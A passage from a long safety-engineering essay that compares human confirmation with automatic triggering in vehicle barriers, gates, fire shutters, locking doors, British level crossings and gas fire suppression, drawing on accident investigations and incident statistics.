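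Monthly maintenance missed both faults. The checklist had no entry for the loops, and the investigators saw a worker fill it in after finishing the job. Nasatka, which made the barrier and had the maintenance contract, told the investigators that it always tested the loops, but it did not know that the South Gate had a second set.

Correct wiring alone might not have saved the van. The control system stopped the barrier wherever it was, whether rising or falling, and did not then lower it. The designers had planned for a barrier that has just begun to rise under a car, where stopping is sensible, but not for a van driving toward a barrier that is halfway down. In that case, even a loop that works perfectly will stop the barrier in the van's path.

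The control panel also made mistakes easy. The buttons for vehicles entering and leaving looked identical, were close together in a straight row and had no labels to match them to the barriers. Drivers could not easily see the traffic light, and the gate arm hid it when raised.

Nasatka had pointed out in the project papers that it was not a traffic-safety firm, and had recommended a safety review before installation. The security office, the project manager, the manufacturer and the guard company each had a share of the work, but none was assigned to study traffic safety, so nobody carried out the review.

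There had been plenty of warning. The investigators listed 12 incidents at the two gates between October 2003 and April 2005, including the mail van and one collision two weeks after it. In seven, a vehicle hit a rising barrier. The investigators attributed four to driver error, such as changing lanes late or assuming that a barrier would lower by itself, and one involved a school bus whose driver had lost control. None of the entries describes an attack. The guard company had reported every incident to the security office, which filed the reports in a database, but no one had a formal duty to look for a pattern.

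### The same mistake with working sensors

On 8 June 2005, two months after the mail van, a man drove up to the North Gate with a child in a safety seat behind him. An officer checked his badge and told him to go ahead. The officer thought barrier 2 was up and meant to lower it, but it was still down from the previous vehicle, and he pressed the "up" button.

This time the loops worked. Staff had tested them before the accident, and a security camera showed the barrier starting to rise just before the car reached the loops, then stopping when they detected the car. By then the barrier was about halfway up, and the car hit it. Both air bags went off, and the driver hurt his wrist and chin. The child had no visible injuries.

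The Department of Energy blamed the officer's inattention but also found that he was doing two people's jobs while a colleague took a break. The procedure did not require him to check that the barrier was down before he let a car through. It called for leaving the barriers down during busy periods, but the guards weren't doing that.

The June accident is the clearer case of a false activation. In April, according to the investigators, a closed barrier opened too slowly for the van. In June, a barrier that was safely out of the way rose in front of a family car because a person gave the command. In both accidents, the human in the loop had looked at the driver, checked his badge and correctly decided that he was no threat, but the badge check did not establish where the barrier was.

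Soon after the mail van crash, the Department of Energy's *Potential Problems With Active Vehicle Security Barriers* (2005) counted three other accidental barrier activations elsewhere since July 2004 and at least six more since 1999. Operator error was the most common cause, ahead of faulty equipment and mistakes by drivers. The numbers are small, and the bulletin called its information preliminary. The counts were probably too low, since none of the 12 Germantown incidents was in the department's central reporting system.

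Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California reported a dozen pop-up barrier incidents over three years. In July 2008, a guard there raised a barrier by mistake while a garbage truck was driving across it.

At Sandia National Laboratories, installers put the barriers so close to metal gates and fences that the sensors had trouble detecting vehicles, so someone set the sensors to their minimum sensitivity. That made them unreliable, and managers added a rule that a second person must visually confirm that a vehicle was clear before the operator raised a barrier. The guard at the controls once skipped that step, and the barrier lifted a supply truck three feet off the ground and dropped it. In September 2006, a barrier came up under a security captain's vehicle and left him with back and neck pain. The Department of Energy traced that accident to operator error, poor training and changes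 to the console that nobody had properly explained to the operators.

Sandia tried almost exactly what supporters of human confirmation recommend, but it failed because a busy guard had to remember to make the check every time. A presence sensor of normal sensitivity, placed farther from the metalwork, would not have relied on anyone remembering.

Still, these accidents are poor evidence for letting barriers act alone. Nearly all of them happened while guards were letting ordinary traffic through, so we can learn little from them about how well a guard judges a real alarm. The Colorado barrier was automatic, and it also hit an innocent driver. None of the reports gives the number of times the barriers moved, so they can't be used to calculate whether guards or automatic triggers make more mistakes per movement. The accidents do show that a barrier needs a sensor to check the road even when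 a guard operates it.

### What would have prevented these accidents

The most direct remedy for the April accident is to fix the order in which the barrier and traffic arm move, so that it doesn't depend on the guard. In one layout in the 2017 military criteria, a barrier that is normally closed opens before the traffic arm in front of it rises, and it closes only after the arm has come down. Even if the guard presses the button early, the arm stays down until the barrier is open. The arm at Germantown was supposed to hold vehicles back until the barrier was fully down, but it began to rise about three seconds after the guard pressed the button, when the barrier could still need another three seconds to finish lowering.

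Preventing another accident like the one in June requires sensors farther from the barrier. A loop that detects a car only when it has almost arrived can stop a rising barrier but cannot lower it in time. If the loop reaches far enough up the road, the barrier never starts to rise. A controller that lowered the barrier again whenever a vehicle appeared would also help, but an attacker could then open the gate by driving at it, which may be why the Germantown system stopped in place.

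The Department of Energy told its sites to test every barrier and its safety features at the start of each shift, and to put a wall or guard between the entry and exit buttons. That test would have found the loops that weren't working at the South Gate on the first morning, but it would not have helped the driver in June, because the loops in that case had passed their test.

In 2009 the department wrote that no guidance existed on designing and running these barriers, although the military had already published its own for base gates. *Practice for Selection, Integration, and Verification of Active Vehicle Barrier Safety Devices* (2022), from the American standards organisation ASTM, fills part of that gap and lists unwanted collisions between barriers and authorised vehicles among the risks it addresses. Its title includes verification, the step missed at Germantown, where the contractor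 chose and installed a second loop but nobody verified that it worked.

Civilian owners have more freedom than military bases do. In a separate guide to choosing vehicle barriers, updated in November 2025, ASTM tells military users to use it with the Department of Defense criteria. Other owners may need to check their own requirements and the local code. A shopping centre that installs the same steel plate as an army base may therefore have no duty to give drivers four seconds of warning.

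### Gates and shutters that close on people

The loops at Germantown sensed metal and would not have detected a pedestrian. The military's list of what a barrier's sensors must detect includes bicycles but not pedestrians, which makes some sense at a gate where few people walk across the barrier. But outside an apartment building or in a school corridor, the person in danger is usually on foot and often a child.

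In the summer of 2010, powered gates crushed two girls in Britain within days of each other, a six-year-old in Manchester and a five-year-old in Bridgend. Such gates move slowly, but they can stop a child from breathing if the motor keeps pushing after the gate reaches her, and a small child may not be able to push back or shout.

Most automatic gates open and close all day with no one watching, so the usual protections are built into the gate. A rubber edge stops or reverses it on contact, a light beam stops it before contact, and mesh covers the gaps where an arm could go through. The European standard for powered doors and gates, EN 12453, limits how hard they may press. In a narrow gap, the force may peak at no more than 400 newtons, about the weight of a 40 kg load, and must drop below 150 newtons within three-quarters of a second.

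The American standard, UL 325, addresses the unwired loop. It requires two independent protections wherever the gate could trap a person, and the controller has to check that the sensors it relies on are connected and working. If one is missing, the gate no longer runs automatically and moves only while somebody holds down the button. Under a similar rule, the barriers at the South Gate would not have run normally after the contractor forgot the wires, and someone would have had to investigate.

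Fire shutters are a harder case because stopping one can let a fire spread to the rest of the building. A shutter is a steel curtain that drops across a corridor or stairwell when a detector senses smoke. Many fall under their own weight, so they close even in a power cut. Waiting for a person to confirm the fire could let smoke fill the only way out, and on most nights nobody is in a school to confirm it.

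In Japan, a falling shutter killed a boy at a primary school in Urawa, north of Tokyo, in 1998, and another seriously injured a child at a school in nearby Tokorozawa in 2004. The government changed the building rules in 2005. A new shutter on an escape route may carry no more than 10 joules of kinetic energy as it closes, so a 200 kg shutter must descend at less than about 0.32 metres a second. A heavy shutter must also stop within 5 cm after touching a person and resume closing once the person has moved away.

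The requirement to resume closing lets the rule protect against fire as well as protect children. A shutter that stopped permanently at the first touch would leave a gap for smoke, and a fallen chair could hold it open. A shutter that resumes loses a few seconds of protection for each person who gets in the way. It still closes without human confirmation, and a child under it no longer depends on an adult being nearby. However, the rule applied only to new shutters, so older ones without this protection may stay in use for a long time.

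### Doors that lock on an alarm

A door that locks when an alarm goes off can harm people without touching them. It may save people in a classroom by keeping an attacker out, but it may also kill them if there is a fire and they cannot open it.

American fire codes mostly prevent locked doors from trapping people by treating the two sides of the door differently. The National Fire Protection Association's *Life Safety Code* generally requires that people inside be able to open an exit door without a key, a tool or special knowledge, but it lets the outside stay locked. A school can therefore automatically lock every classroom door against the corridor at once, and a false alarm won't trap anyone inside. But it may strand a pupil who was in the toilet when the doors locked.

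The code allows some doors to stay locked for a short time after someone pushes them. Shops and hospitals use delayed exit locks, which sound an alarm when the door is pushed and release it after 15 seconds, or 30 if the authorities agree. These locks must release at once if the sprinklers or fire detectors operate or the power fails. This keeps people from being trapped, but it also means a thief can open the door by setting off the fire alarm.

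Some doors lock with an electromagnet that releases when a sensor detects someone approaching from inside. Since the sensor may fail, the code also requires a button near the door that lets the person inside cut the magnet's power directly for at least 30 seconds, bypassing the electronics that locked it. The mail van's driver had no such button and had to trust that the guard had got it right.

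## Does a person or a sensor check a railway crossing more reliably?

Railway crossing barriers that close off the whole road can trap someone on the track, so a person or a sensor has to check the crossing before a train arrives. Britain does this in three ways. A signaller, who controls the signals for a stretch of line, checks some crossings through a window and others on closed-circuit television (CCTV), while radar and laser sensors check the newest kind. The barriers are otherwise much alike, so these crossings are one of the few places where we can compare a person with a sensor doing the same job.

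Waiting also costs less here than at a road barrier, because if a signaller hesitates, the signal stays red and the train stops.

### From the first warning to the green signal

At Helpston, near Peterborough, the signal box overlooks the crossing. The signaller presses a control, which starts the flashing road lights and an alarm and then lowers the barriers. Once they are down, the signaller looks through the windows for trapped people or vehicles and presses "crossing clear". The signaller can set a route for a train only after doing this. In one closure described in *Near miss at Helpston manually controlled barrier level crossing, 21 October 2025* (2026), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the barriers took 35 seconds to come down, and the signaller confirmed that the crossing was clear six seconds later.

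The interlocking, which links signals, points and crossings, enforces this order. At Craven Arms in Shropshire, the "crossing clear" button works only when the barriers are fully down, according to RAIB's *Near miss between a train and heavy goods vehicle near Craven Arms* (2024). Pressing it frees a lever that the signaller must move before clearing the signals. Moving the lever also disables the "raise barriers" button, so the signaller can't open the road in front of a train.

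At a crossing monitored by CCTV, the signaller may be many miles away. An approaching train or the signaller starts the closing sequence, and the signaller checks the picture when the barriers are down. Pressing "crossing clear" usually switches the picture off, so the signaller normally doesn't check again.

A crossing with obstacle detection starts to close when an approaching train reaches a set point on the line. According to *Introducing Automated Obstacle Detection to British Level Crossings* (Dent and Marinov, 2017), radar and lidar, which locates objects by bouncing laser pulses off them, then scan the crossing. If they find nothing once it has closed, the train gets a signal to proceed. If they find something, the barriers stop coming down. The signaller can raise and lower them until the sensors show an empty crossing. If the sensors still detect something, Network Rail, which owns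 the tracks, sends a team to look.

The signaller at such a crossing has no camera picture or direct view. They can move the barriers, but they can't tell whether a detected object is a child or a fallen box, or notice a person the sensors have missed.

### What signallers miss on the screen

The best evidence on human checks comes from RAIB's *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020). RAIB reviewed 20 of its own investigations and 19 by the rail industry, and searched Network Rail's daily incident logs from 2014 to 2018 for similar events. This gave 337 incidents of five kinds, including cases where signallers let trains into sections of track where people were working. Investigators also watched and interviewed signallers at four sites.

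In 64 of the incidents, a signaller cleared the signals for a train while someone, typically a pedestrian, was inside the barriers of a CCTV crossing. That is about 13 a year across the network's roughly 440 such crossings, or one recorded case per crossing about every 35 years. Some cases probably went unrecorded, because the log includes only those where somebody noticed the trapped person.

Two of the 64 happened at Enfield Lock in north London in 2015. On 12 August a pedestrian started across while the lights were flashing and the barriers were coming down, did not get out in time, and stayed in a corner of the crossing while two trains passed. On 2 September a train driver reported seeing another person inside the barriers. In both cases the pedestrian's clothing did not stand out on the screen, and the industry's investigators raised concerns about the signallers' concentration and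 the picture quality.

Standing still in a corner is sensible, but it makes a person harder to see because movement is easier to notice. Signallers don't normally have to watch the barriers come down. If they look away to set a route for another train, they may look back at the screen and miss someone who arrived in the meantime, an effect known as change blindness. Signallers learn to sweep the picture in a figure of eight, and experienced ones pause at certain points to catch movement and look closely at known hiding places.

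RAIB cites an industry manual that puts reliability above 99% for typical signalling tasks, but warns that outside pressures can make errors many times more likely. Nobody has a comparable figure for spotting trapped people, because the records include only those whom signallers missed. If signallers missed one trapped person in a hundred, the 64 misses would mean that about 6,400 people had been trapped in five years, or roughly three a year at each CCTV crossing. If a poor picture and a ringing telephone made errors ten times as likely, the signaller would miss one trapped person in ten.

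RAIB named five interacting influences on signallers' decisions: workload, the design of equipment, the management of competence, experience, and the way Network Rail organised its local managers. Network Rail's methods for predicting workload at new computer workstations did not fully measure the thinking and monitoring the job required. At one new workstation, Network Rail installed fewer screens than signallers had asked for and added the extra ones only after an accident. Network Rail research suggested that instructions and procedures contained only about half of what experienced signallers knew about their area. The managers who assessed signallers often lacked the qualification to do so, and their basic duties took 68 hours a week, according to a Network Rail report.

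These influences come from all five kinds of incident, and both detailed industry reports on trapped pedestrians concern Enfield Lock, so attention and picture quality are better supported than management structure as causes of a missed pedestrian. But industry investigators may have stopped looking for causes too early. They attributed the event to a slip or lapse by the signaller in 15 of their 19 reports, and all 19 prescribed retraining, monitoring or development for the signaller.

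### Are crossings with sensors safer?

One way to compare them is by accidents per crossing. This table combines the number of crossings in May 2025 with the number of accidents, excluding suicides, in the ten years to March 2023.

| Type of crossing | Crossings | Deaths of users | Collisions with vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full barriers, watched directly | 156 | 1 | 0 |
| Full barriers, CCTV | 444 | 4 | 4 |
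| Full barriers, obstacle detection | 136 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic half barriers, no check | 404 | 11 | 23 |

The published inventory prints 44 for CCTV crossings, but its total only adds up with 444.

Nobody died at crossings with obstacle detection, but the numbers are too small to show much. At the death rate of CCTV crossings, 136 crossings would average about 1.2 deaths in ten years, with a 30% chance of none. The true chance is higher because Network Rail installed many of the sensors during the decade. The record is therefore consistent with sensors being better than signallers, equally good or somewhat worse.

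Somebody can climb over a barrier after the signaller has pressed the button, so a death does not always mean that a check failed. The only person to die at a British level crossing in 2023/24 was on a moped at a CCTV crossing, according to *Level crossings*, a summary by RSSB, the rail industry's safety body. The table does not include that death, which would bring the CCTV total to five in eleven years.

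Half-barrier crossings do much worse, partly because they lack a check and partly because they leave the exit side of the road open, which lets drivers weave around the barriers.

Network Rail also scores each crossing with a risk model. A letter from A (worst) to M gives the risk to an individual user, and a number from 1 (worst) to 13 gives the risk to everyone, including people on the train. Dent and Marinov averaged the scores by type and got H5 both for CCTV crossings and for barriers that a person watches directly. Their averages do not include crossings with obstacle detection. One such crossing, Allens West in north-east England, has a score of J4, which means less risk to each user than H5 but more in total. About 5,500 vehicles and 350 pedestrians and cyclists use it every day. A crossing on a busy road can have a worse total even if its check is excellent, so we can't use these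 scores to tell which check is more reliable.

An older estimate for CCTV crossings alone put their total harm at 0.7 to 1 "fatalities and weighted injuries" a year, a measure that counts ten major injuries as one death. Divided by today's number of crossings, that would be about 0.002 per crossing per year. RSSB compared the risk of sensors and signallers directly in *Further work on obstacle detection at level crossings* (2010), but it finished the project years before most British sensor crossings existed.

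Incidents in which a train hit a pedestrian, or the crossing itself trapped or struck someone, made up 91% of the older CCTV estimate. A sensor must therefore be good at detecting people on foot to improve on the signaller, but many of the foreign systems that Dent and Marinov review were not designed for that. German engineers set their radar to detect vehicles, cyclists and adult-sized pedestrians but to ignore small children, partly to avoid false alarms. The Italian railways set a minimum object size of half a cubic metre, several times the volume of an adult, and their system had trouble in heavy rain.

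In American trials, reliability varied widely with the type of sensor. A laser scanner combined with video succeeded in 97% of tests, with one missed object and one false alarm. Infrared and ultrasonic detectors used together succeeded in 98.5% and missed a motorbike. Judging by these percentages, each system had fewer than 70 tests, too few to establish the reliability a railway needs. A single radar detected only 65% of stationary objects. Another 24% of its results were false alarms caused by pedestrians standing near the crossing, and the rest were missed objects.

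The British combination of radar and lidar may do better than any of these, because each sensor can make up for some of the other's weaknesses, but its results may not apply to later systems. Network Rail's current specification, NR (2018), does not require a particular technology.

False alarms can create danger too. In a Dutch trial, the railway had to close the crossing earlier so that a train could brake if the sensors detected something. Closure now began 42 seconds before the train arrived, up from 25, and some pedestrians climbed over the barriers instead of waiting. The sensors detected them and stopped trains, which caused delays and put passengers at risk from heavy braking. In a second trial, the railway disconnected the sensors from the trains, so a detection only raised the exit barrier to let people out. The wait went back to 25 seconds.

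### When the signaller bypasses the safeguard

Three recent British incidents happened at crossings that a signaller checks through a window. No signaller in these incidents looked for a trapped person and failed to see one.

At Craven Arms on 22 July 2024, the signaller bypassed a safeguard. They had closed the crossing for a track-measuring train, but its driver asked for a different route. Cancelling the first route started a 70-second timer that kept the crossing locked. With traffic building up, the signaller went out to a roadside control box, which works independently of the interlocking, and raised the barriers. They later closed the crossing and raised the barriers from the box again. When they set the new route, they had forgotten that the road was open. The interlocking did not block the route, because raising the barriers from the box had left the locking lever in the position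 for a closed crossing. The train missed a lorry by about two seconds.

At Redcar, on 1 May 2024, the interlocking worked, but the signaller overrode it without making the check that the rules required. RAIB's *Passenger train collision with a road vehicle at Redcar level crossing* (2025) describes how the signaller opened the gates between two trains to clear a queue of traffic, took a telephone call and forgot that the road was open. The interlocking held the signal at red, but the panel bulb that should have shown this had failed, and the signaller concluded that the equipment was faulty. The signaller could have seen the open gates by walking to the window, but instead gave the train driver permission by radio to pass the red signal. The train hit a car at 23 mph (37 km/h) and broke some of the car driver's ribs.

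Another bypass happened at Helpston on 21 October 2025. The signaller had correctly checked the crossing and closed it for three trains. After two had passed, the signaller forgot the third and tried to raise the barriers, but the interlocking prevented it. The barriers had failed recently, so the signaller assumed another fault and pressed a plunger that overrides the interlocking. The signaller had looked right, along the main line, but the third train, a freight train, was coming from the left. The barriers began to rise as it approached and were fully up while it was still on the crossing. Nobody was hurt.

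At both Redcar and Helpston, the signaller mistook a working safeguard for a broken one. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A control that doesn't respond looks the same whether a train is coming or a wire has come loose. A display that showed why the control wasn't responding, such as "train approaching from the left", might have prevented the mistake at Helpston.

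Bypassing had also become routine at two of the boxes. At Craven Arms, someone had opened the door of the roadside control box 359 times in under three years, though sometimes for maintenance. At Helpston, signallers had pressed the plunger 183 times in about eight months, often several times for a single opening. A paper seal should have covered the plunger, but nobody had replaced it since it was broken in July. Signallers used the plunger during engineering work because, according to witnesses, the only alternative was to pump each barrier up and down by hand, without road lights or alarms.

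Signallers still need the overrides, because track equipment does fail and a road can't stay shut until an engineer arrives. These incidents are also a biased sample, since no one investigates when a signaller bypasses a real fault and nothing happens. But the interlocking is clearly worth having. At Moreton-on-Lugg in 2010, a signaller raised the barriers with a train approaching, and no engineered safeguard prevented it. The train struck two cars in a fatal accident.

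### When people take over from the sensors

Sensors spread partly because signallers were running out of capacity. Rail Engineer, a trade magazine, explains that one person can watch only so many crossings by CCTV, so larger control centres needed obstacle detection. When the automatic system fails, checking the crossings goes back to someone who already has too much to do. Yabbadabba, who writes as a signaller on a British rail forum, says their panel got obstacle detection because it was too big to pass a workload assessment with CCTV. They expected to have to check crossings by camera whenever the sensors failed, and were not looking forward to it. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but a railway could easily test the claim by measuring workload during a failure.

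Early on 7 August 2015, a train went over Tinsley's crossing in Lincolnshire, which has obstacle detection, before the barriers were fully down, because the signaller had forgotten to lower them. Signalling equipment had failed nearby, so the signal protecting Tinsley's would not clear and an attendant had to work the next crossing, South Drove, by hand. Tinsley's still worked, but the signaller, who was in Lincoln, had to lower its barriers before letting any train past the red signal. The signaller arranged for the attendant to close South Drove and radioed the driver permission to proceed, but forgot about Tinsley's, which the train would reach first. The road lights at Tinsley's came on just in time for an approaching car to stop.

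The sensors at Tinsley's did not miss anything. They normally protect people by keeping a signal at red until the crossing is clear, but this protection no longer applied once the signaller authorised the driver to pass the signal. The signaller then had to remember a step that was normally automatic while dealing with a failure elsewhere. Route cards listing the conditions for each movement were meant to help in such situations, but the signaller did not use them.

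RAIB found a similar weakness in software that sets routes for trains automatically. The software lets one signaller handle far more traffic, but signallers feel detached from the work and face extra tasks when they have to intervene. They could practise handling failures in simulators, but at some centres only new signallers and those on development plans trained in them.

### A locked gate and a waiting crowd

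At Farnborough North station in Hampshire, passengers have to cross the tracks on foot. An attendant in a cabin follows red and green lights that warn of trains, and can lock the gates at both ends of the crossing. RAIB's *Near miss at Farnborough North footpath level crossing* (2023) describes what happened on 19 May 2022, when 144 people, mostly school and college students, got off a train and waited behind a locked gate.

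The lights turned green and the attendant unlocked the gates. A screen on the platform showed the next train as cancelled, but it was running late and would pass through without stopping. After 48 seconds the lights turned red. The attendant turned the switch to lock the gates, but the magnets could only hold a gate that was already closed, and each person was holding it open for the next. The attendant shouted from the cabin, but about 25 people crossed after the lights had changed, until the attendant ran out and shut the gate.

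The crossing was clear six seconds before the train passed. The driver had seen the crowd and braked from 69 to 35 mph. Without the braking, the margin would have been about four seconds.

The locked gate kept people off the track, but it also gathered them into a dense queue that started moving all at once when the gate was unlocked. RAIB estimated that the whole group needed about 102 seconds to cross, but the lights gave only 31 seconds' warning of a train at full speed. The attendant could not know that everyone would have time to cross when he or she unlocked the gate on a green light. A 2014 study of the crossing had already found that people in groups tended to follow those in front without checking the lights.

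If the gates had been linked to the railway signals, trains could have waited until the crossing was empty. In 2014, the rail safety regulator suggested considering this if Network Rail could not close the crossing. That October, a safety workshop recommended a temporary footbridge, with an attendant and locking gates for the six months or so until the bridge was ready. Network Rail then dropped the temporary bridge and still had an attendant at the crossing seven and a half years later.

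## When should fire suppression discharge without a person's decision?

A fire keeps growing while somebody checks the alarm, unlike at a railway crossing, where a red signal can keep the train away during the check. Engineers often estimate the heat output of a very fast-growing fire, in kilowatts, as 0.19 times the square of the seconds since ignition. On that model, the fire gives off about 6 megawatts after three minutes and about 25 after six, so doubling the time quadruples the heat output.

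Whether a system should discharge at once also depends on the suppressant it uses. Water from a sprinkler damages property, while carbon dioxide can kill everyone in the room. In the rule that weighs harm averted against harm to bystanders (B), B is close to zero for the sprinkler and may be several deaths for the gas.

### What each agent does to people

| Agent | How it fights the fire | Effect on someone in the room |
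|---|---|---|
| Water from a sprinkler | Cools the fire and wets whatever is near it | Soaks them and may push smoke down to head height |
| Halocarbon gases | Absorb heat and interrupt the flame | Usually tolerable for a few minutes, though flames turn some of the gas into acid fumes |
| Nitrogen, argon and mixtures | Dilute the oxygen | Usually tolerable for a few minutes |
| Aerosol | Fills the air with fine salt particles that interrupt the flame | Blocks their view and irritates their lungs |
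| High-expansion foam | Buries the fire in bubbles | Disorients them and can suffocate them |
| Carbon dioxide | Absorbs heat and dilutes the oxygen | Can kill within a minute |

Carbon dioxide, unlike nitrogen and argon, is itself poisonous. At 34%, the lowest concentration designers use to flood a room, it leaves about 14% oxygen, which a healthy adult can survive for a while. But the gas also kills by depressing the central nervous system, according to Skaggs's paper *Examining the Risks of Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, written for the 1998 Halon Options conference on fire-fighting gases.

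The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the danger of carbon dioxide systems in 2000 because owners were replacing halon, which is safer for people but damages the ozone layer. The agency worried that people who were used to halon would not realise how carbon dioxide could harm them. The effects below come from EPA's *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*.

| Carbon dioxide in the air | Effect |
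|---|---|
| 4 to 7% | Headache, laboured breathing, disturbed sight and hearing |
| 7 to 10% | Dizziness and unconsciousness, within a few minutes to an hour |
| 10 to 15% | Severe muscle twitching and unconsciousness within several minutes |
| Over 17% | Loss of purposeful action, convulsions, coma and death within a minute |

A system that floods a room with gas to a concentration of 34% reaches twice the concentration listed in the last row of the table. Someone inside can't be expected to find a stop button after the gas arrives, so any override has to work before the discharge.

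High-expansion foam gives people a little longer. The American hangar standard required at least 3 cubic feet of foam a minute for each square foot of floor. If none of it collapsed, the foam would rise 3 feet (0.9 m) a minute and cover a standing adult in about two minutes.

### Why a sprinkler needs no confirmation

A sprinkler head typically opens at about 68 °C. Burnt toast and cigarette smoke don't heat a ceiling that much, so when a head opens, there is very likely a real fire. Each head opens separately. NFPA Journal (2022), the National Fire Protection Association's magazine, reports that only one head operated in 77% of the American building fires in which sprinklers worked. A mistaken discharge therefore usually wets only part of one room, and waiting for a person to decide would lose valuable time to prevent very little harm.

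Between 2017 and 2021, the death rate in American building fires was 90% lower where there were sprinklers, according to Xplorlabs' *Fire Sprinkler Use and Efficiency* (2024), a summary of NFPA's figures. In 94% of the fires in buildings with sprinklers, the flames stayed in the room or object where they started. Sprinklers may not account for the whole difference in death rates, since buildings that have them are often newer and have better alarms and exits. But even a much smaller effect would justify a device that hardly ever hurts anyone.

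Sprinklers sometimes fail. From 2015 to 2019, they operated in 92% of fires large enough to set them off and controlled 96% of those, or about 88% overall. The figure for American homes from 2017 to 2021 was 93%, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Fire Sprinkler Safety for Homeowners*. A British review found 94% reliability and 99% effectiveness, according to the Fire Protection Association's *Latest review showcases sprinkler successes*. In American records, sprinklers most often fail to operate because somebody shut off the water before the fire.

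Good figures on accidental discharge are harder to find. The trade often quotes one sprinkler head in 16 million a year, which would mean one accident every 16,000 years in a building with 1,000 heads. That figure covers only manufacturing defects and leaves out frozen pipes and heads knocked off by ladders or forklifts. A building owner should expect more leaks than it implies, but requiring a person to confirm each discharge would not prevent them, because a burst pipe leaks whether or not anyone has approved a discharge.

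### From the first detector to the gas

Gas systems usually rely on electronic detectors, which can mistake dust or steam for smoke, so designers put several safeguards between the first alarm and the release of gas.

South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport's *TUN-FIRE-DC1 Tunnel Fire Detection and Suppression Systems* (2024) allows an automatic gas release in the equipment rooms of road tunnels only when two separate detection systems confirm a fire. One of them draws air through pipes and tests it for smoke. Each of its alarm levels requires more smoke than the one before. The first sends a worker to look, the second warns the fire control system, the third starts an evacuation, and only the fourth counts toward releasing the gas.

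Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two detectors gives a false alarm on one day in 100. If the causes are unrelated, both will give false alarms on the same day only about once in 10,000 days. This will happen more often if one cause, such as dust from a drill, can set off both. A system that needs both detectors to activate will also miss a few more fires, about 4% if each detector misses 2%.

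When the detectors agree, an alarm sounds and a countdown begins. According to EPA, American workplace rules require this warning wherever the gas concentration will exceed 4%, and the warning must last long enough for everyone to leave. On passenger ships, the US Coast Guard requires a delay of at least 20 seconds for systems with more than 300 lb (136 kg) of carbon dioxide. A person walking briskly covers about 24 m in that time, which is enough to leave a switch room but may not be enough to climb out of an engine room.

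One insurer suggested delaying the gas only while somebody is in the protected space, so that it discharges immediately if the room is empty. A presence sensor could apply this rule better than a guard, who might not know whether anyone was inside.

An abort switch lets people override the discharge during the countdown. With gases less dangerous than carbon dioxide, it usually holds back the discharge only while somebody keeps pressing it. NFPA 12, the American carbon dioxide standard, does not allow abort switches. A person pressing one would typically be standing in the room that the gas is about to fill, and people escape more reliably if they have no reason to stay.

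When the gas discharges, it roars, fogs the air and disorients anyone still there, making it much harder to leave. Doors should open outward and close by themselves, which lets people out and keeps the gas in. An alarm at the entrance should continue until the air is safe, and rescuers need breathing apparatus. Carbon dioxide is heavier than air and can collect in a pit or tunnel next to the protected room, where people won't have heard the countdown.

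All of this assumes a detector triggers the release. During maintenance something else may trigger it, so the system also needs a lock-out, a valve or switch that blocks the discharge while people work. A valve is better than a switch. At a federal laboratory in Idaho in July 1998, a crew had disabled the gas system electronically before working on circuit breakers. The system discharged anyway, without an alarm, and killed one of the workers. A closed valve in the pipe would have kept the gas out of the building.

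### What sets off the releases that kill

EPA found that carbon dioxide from fire suppression had killed 119 people and injured 152 in 62 incidents. Of these, 51 incidents, with 72 deaths and 145 injuries, had happened since 1975, when records improved. Twenty of the earlier deaths happened in England, and nobody could establish their cause.

Skaggs had looked at what set off the releases. She had a known cause for 37 incidents after 1975:

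| What set off the release | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Work on the gas system itself | 14 |
| Other work near the system | 12 |
| Operator activated the gas by mistake instead of another system | 3 |
| Faulty part or function | 2 |
| Deliberate release during testing or training | 2 |
| Deliberate release during a fire | 2 |
| Accidental release during testing | 1 |
| Accidental release during a fire | 1 |

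Maintenance accounts for 26 of the 37, or 70%. Workers had hit, stepped on or fallen against some part of the system. On one navy ship, a man repairing an overhead light lost his footing and stepped on the activation valve. Requiring a person to confirm the detector's signal before the gas was released would not have helped him, because stepping on the valve released the gas without a signal from the detector.

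The line between human and automatic releases is not always clear, because a person can accidentally trigger a system that then discharges without confirmation. At the Murray Ohio Manufacturing Company, workers doing an installation near a detector triggered it, and it set off the gas. WorkBoat describes a ship's mate who, during a test with a Coast Guard inspector present, held a heat gun to what he took for a temperature sensor. It was a heat actuator, connected by a tube directly to the gas bottle, and it released the carbon dioxide above his head without delay or warning. Rescuers pulled the mate out unconscious and revived him.

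False alarms without such interference are rare among the fatal incidents. EPA's list of causes has three incidents under that heading, and in one of them somebody released the gas deliberately. This may be because the alarm and countdown protect people from automatic releases but not from a worker who steps on a valve. However, EPA counted only releases that hurt someone, so its list can't show what share of automatic releases are dangerous. One aluminium company alone had about 600 carbon dioxide discharges a year.

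The record on ships suggests that manual release is not enough to make carbon dioxide safe. International rules forbid automatic release on ships, except for systems aimed at a particular machine, and the US Coast Guard requires somebody to operate two separate controls. Yet ships and other marine sites accounted for 24 of the 62 incidents, a share EPA considered disproportionate. EPA noted that few crew members were trained on the gas system, and that cleaners and contractors might not know a particular ship's installation.

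In Germany, by contrast, most carbon dioxide systems released the gas automatically, even in occupied rooms. A thorough search of German records found only one accident without a fire. Certified specialists had to install the systems, and an independent body approved them. Nobody counted how many systems each country had or how often they discharged, and German records did not separate deaths caused by gas from those caused by fire. Inspection therefore seems a better explanation for the difference than whether a person or the system decides to release the gas. But the German experience makes it hard to argue that every gas system needs a person to approve the discharge.

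People also die because someone decides not to release the gas. Skaggs notes that her statistics exclude people who died in fires after others deliberately held back the carbon dioxide because it would have killed them. Those deaths should be counted alongside the deaths from accidental releases, because leaving them out makes human confirmation look better than it is.

### A manual release in a locked vault

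A death in Manhattan shows that requiring a person's decision offers little protection if that person doesn't know what the control does. *Total Flooding Carbon Dioxide (CO2) Fire Extinguishing System*, a bulletin from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes an account administrator who was working late in the vault of a securities firm. At 7:10 p.m. a guard looked through a small window, apparently didn't see the administrator, and locked the door.

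The employee tried the telephone without success, then at about 7:35 pulled what looked like a fire alarm, apparently to get help. It sounded an alarm and released the carbon dioxide at the same moment. Firefighters could not get in until someone from the firm opened the vault, and they found the employee dead.

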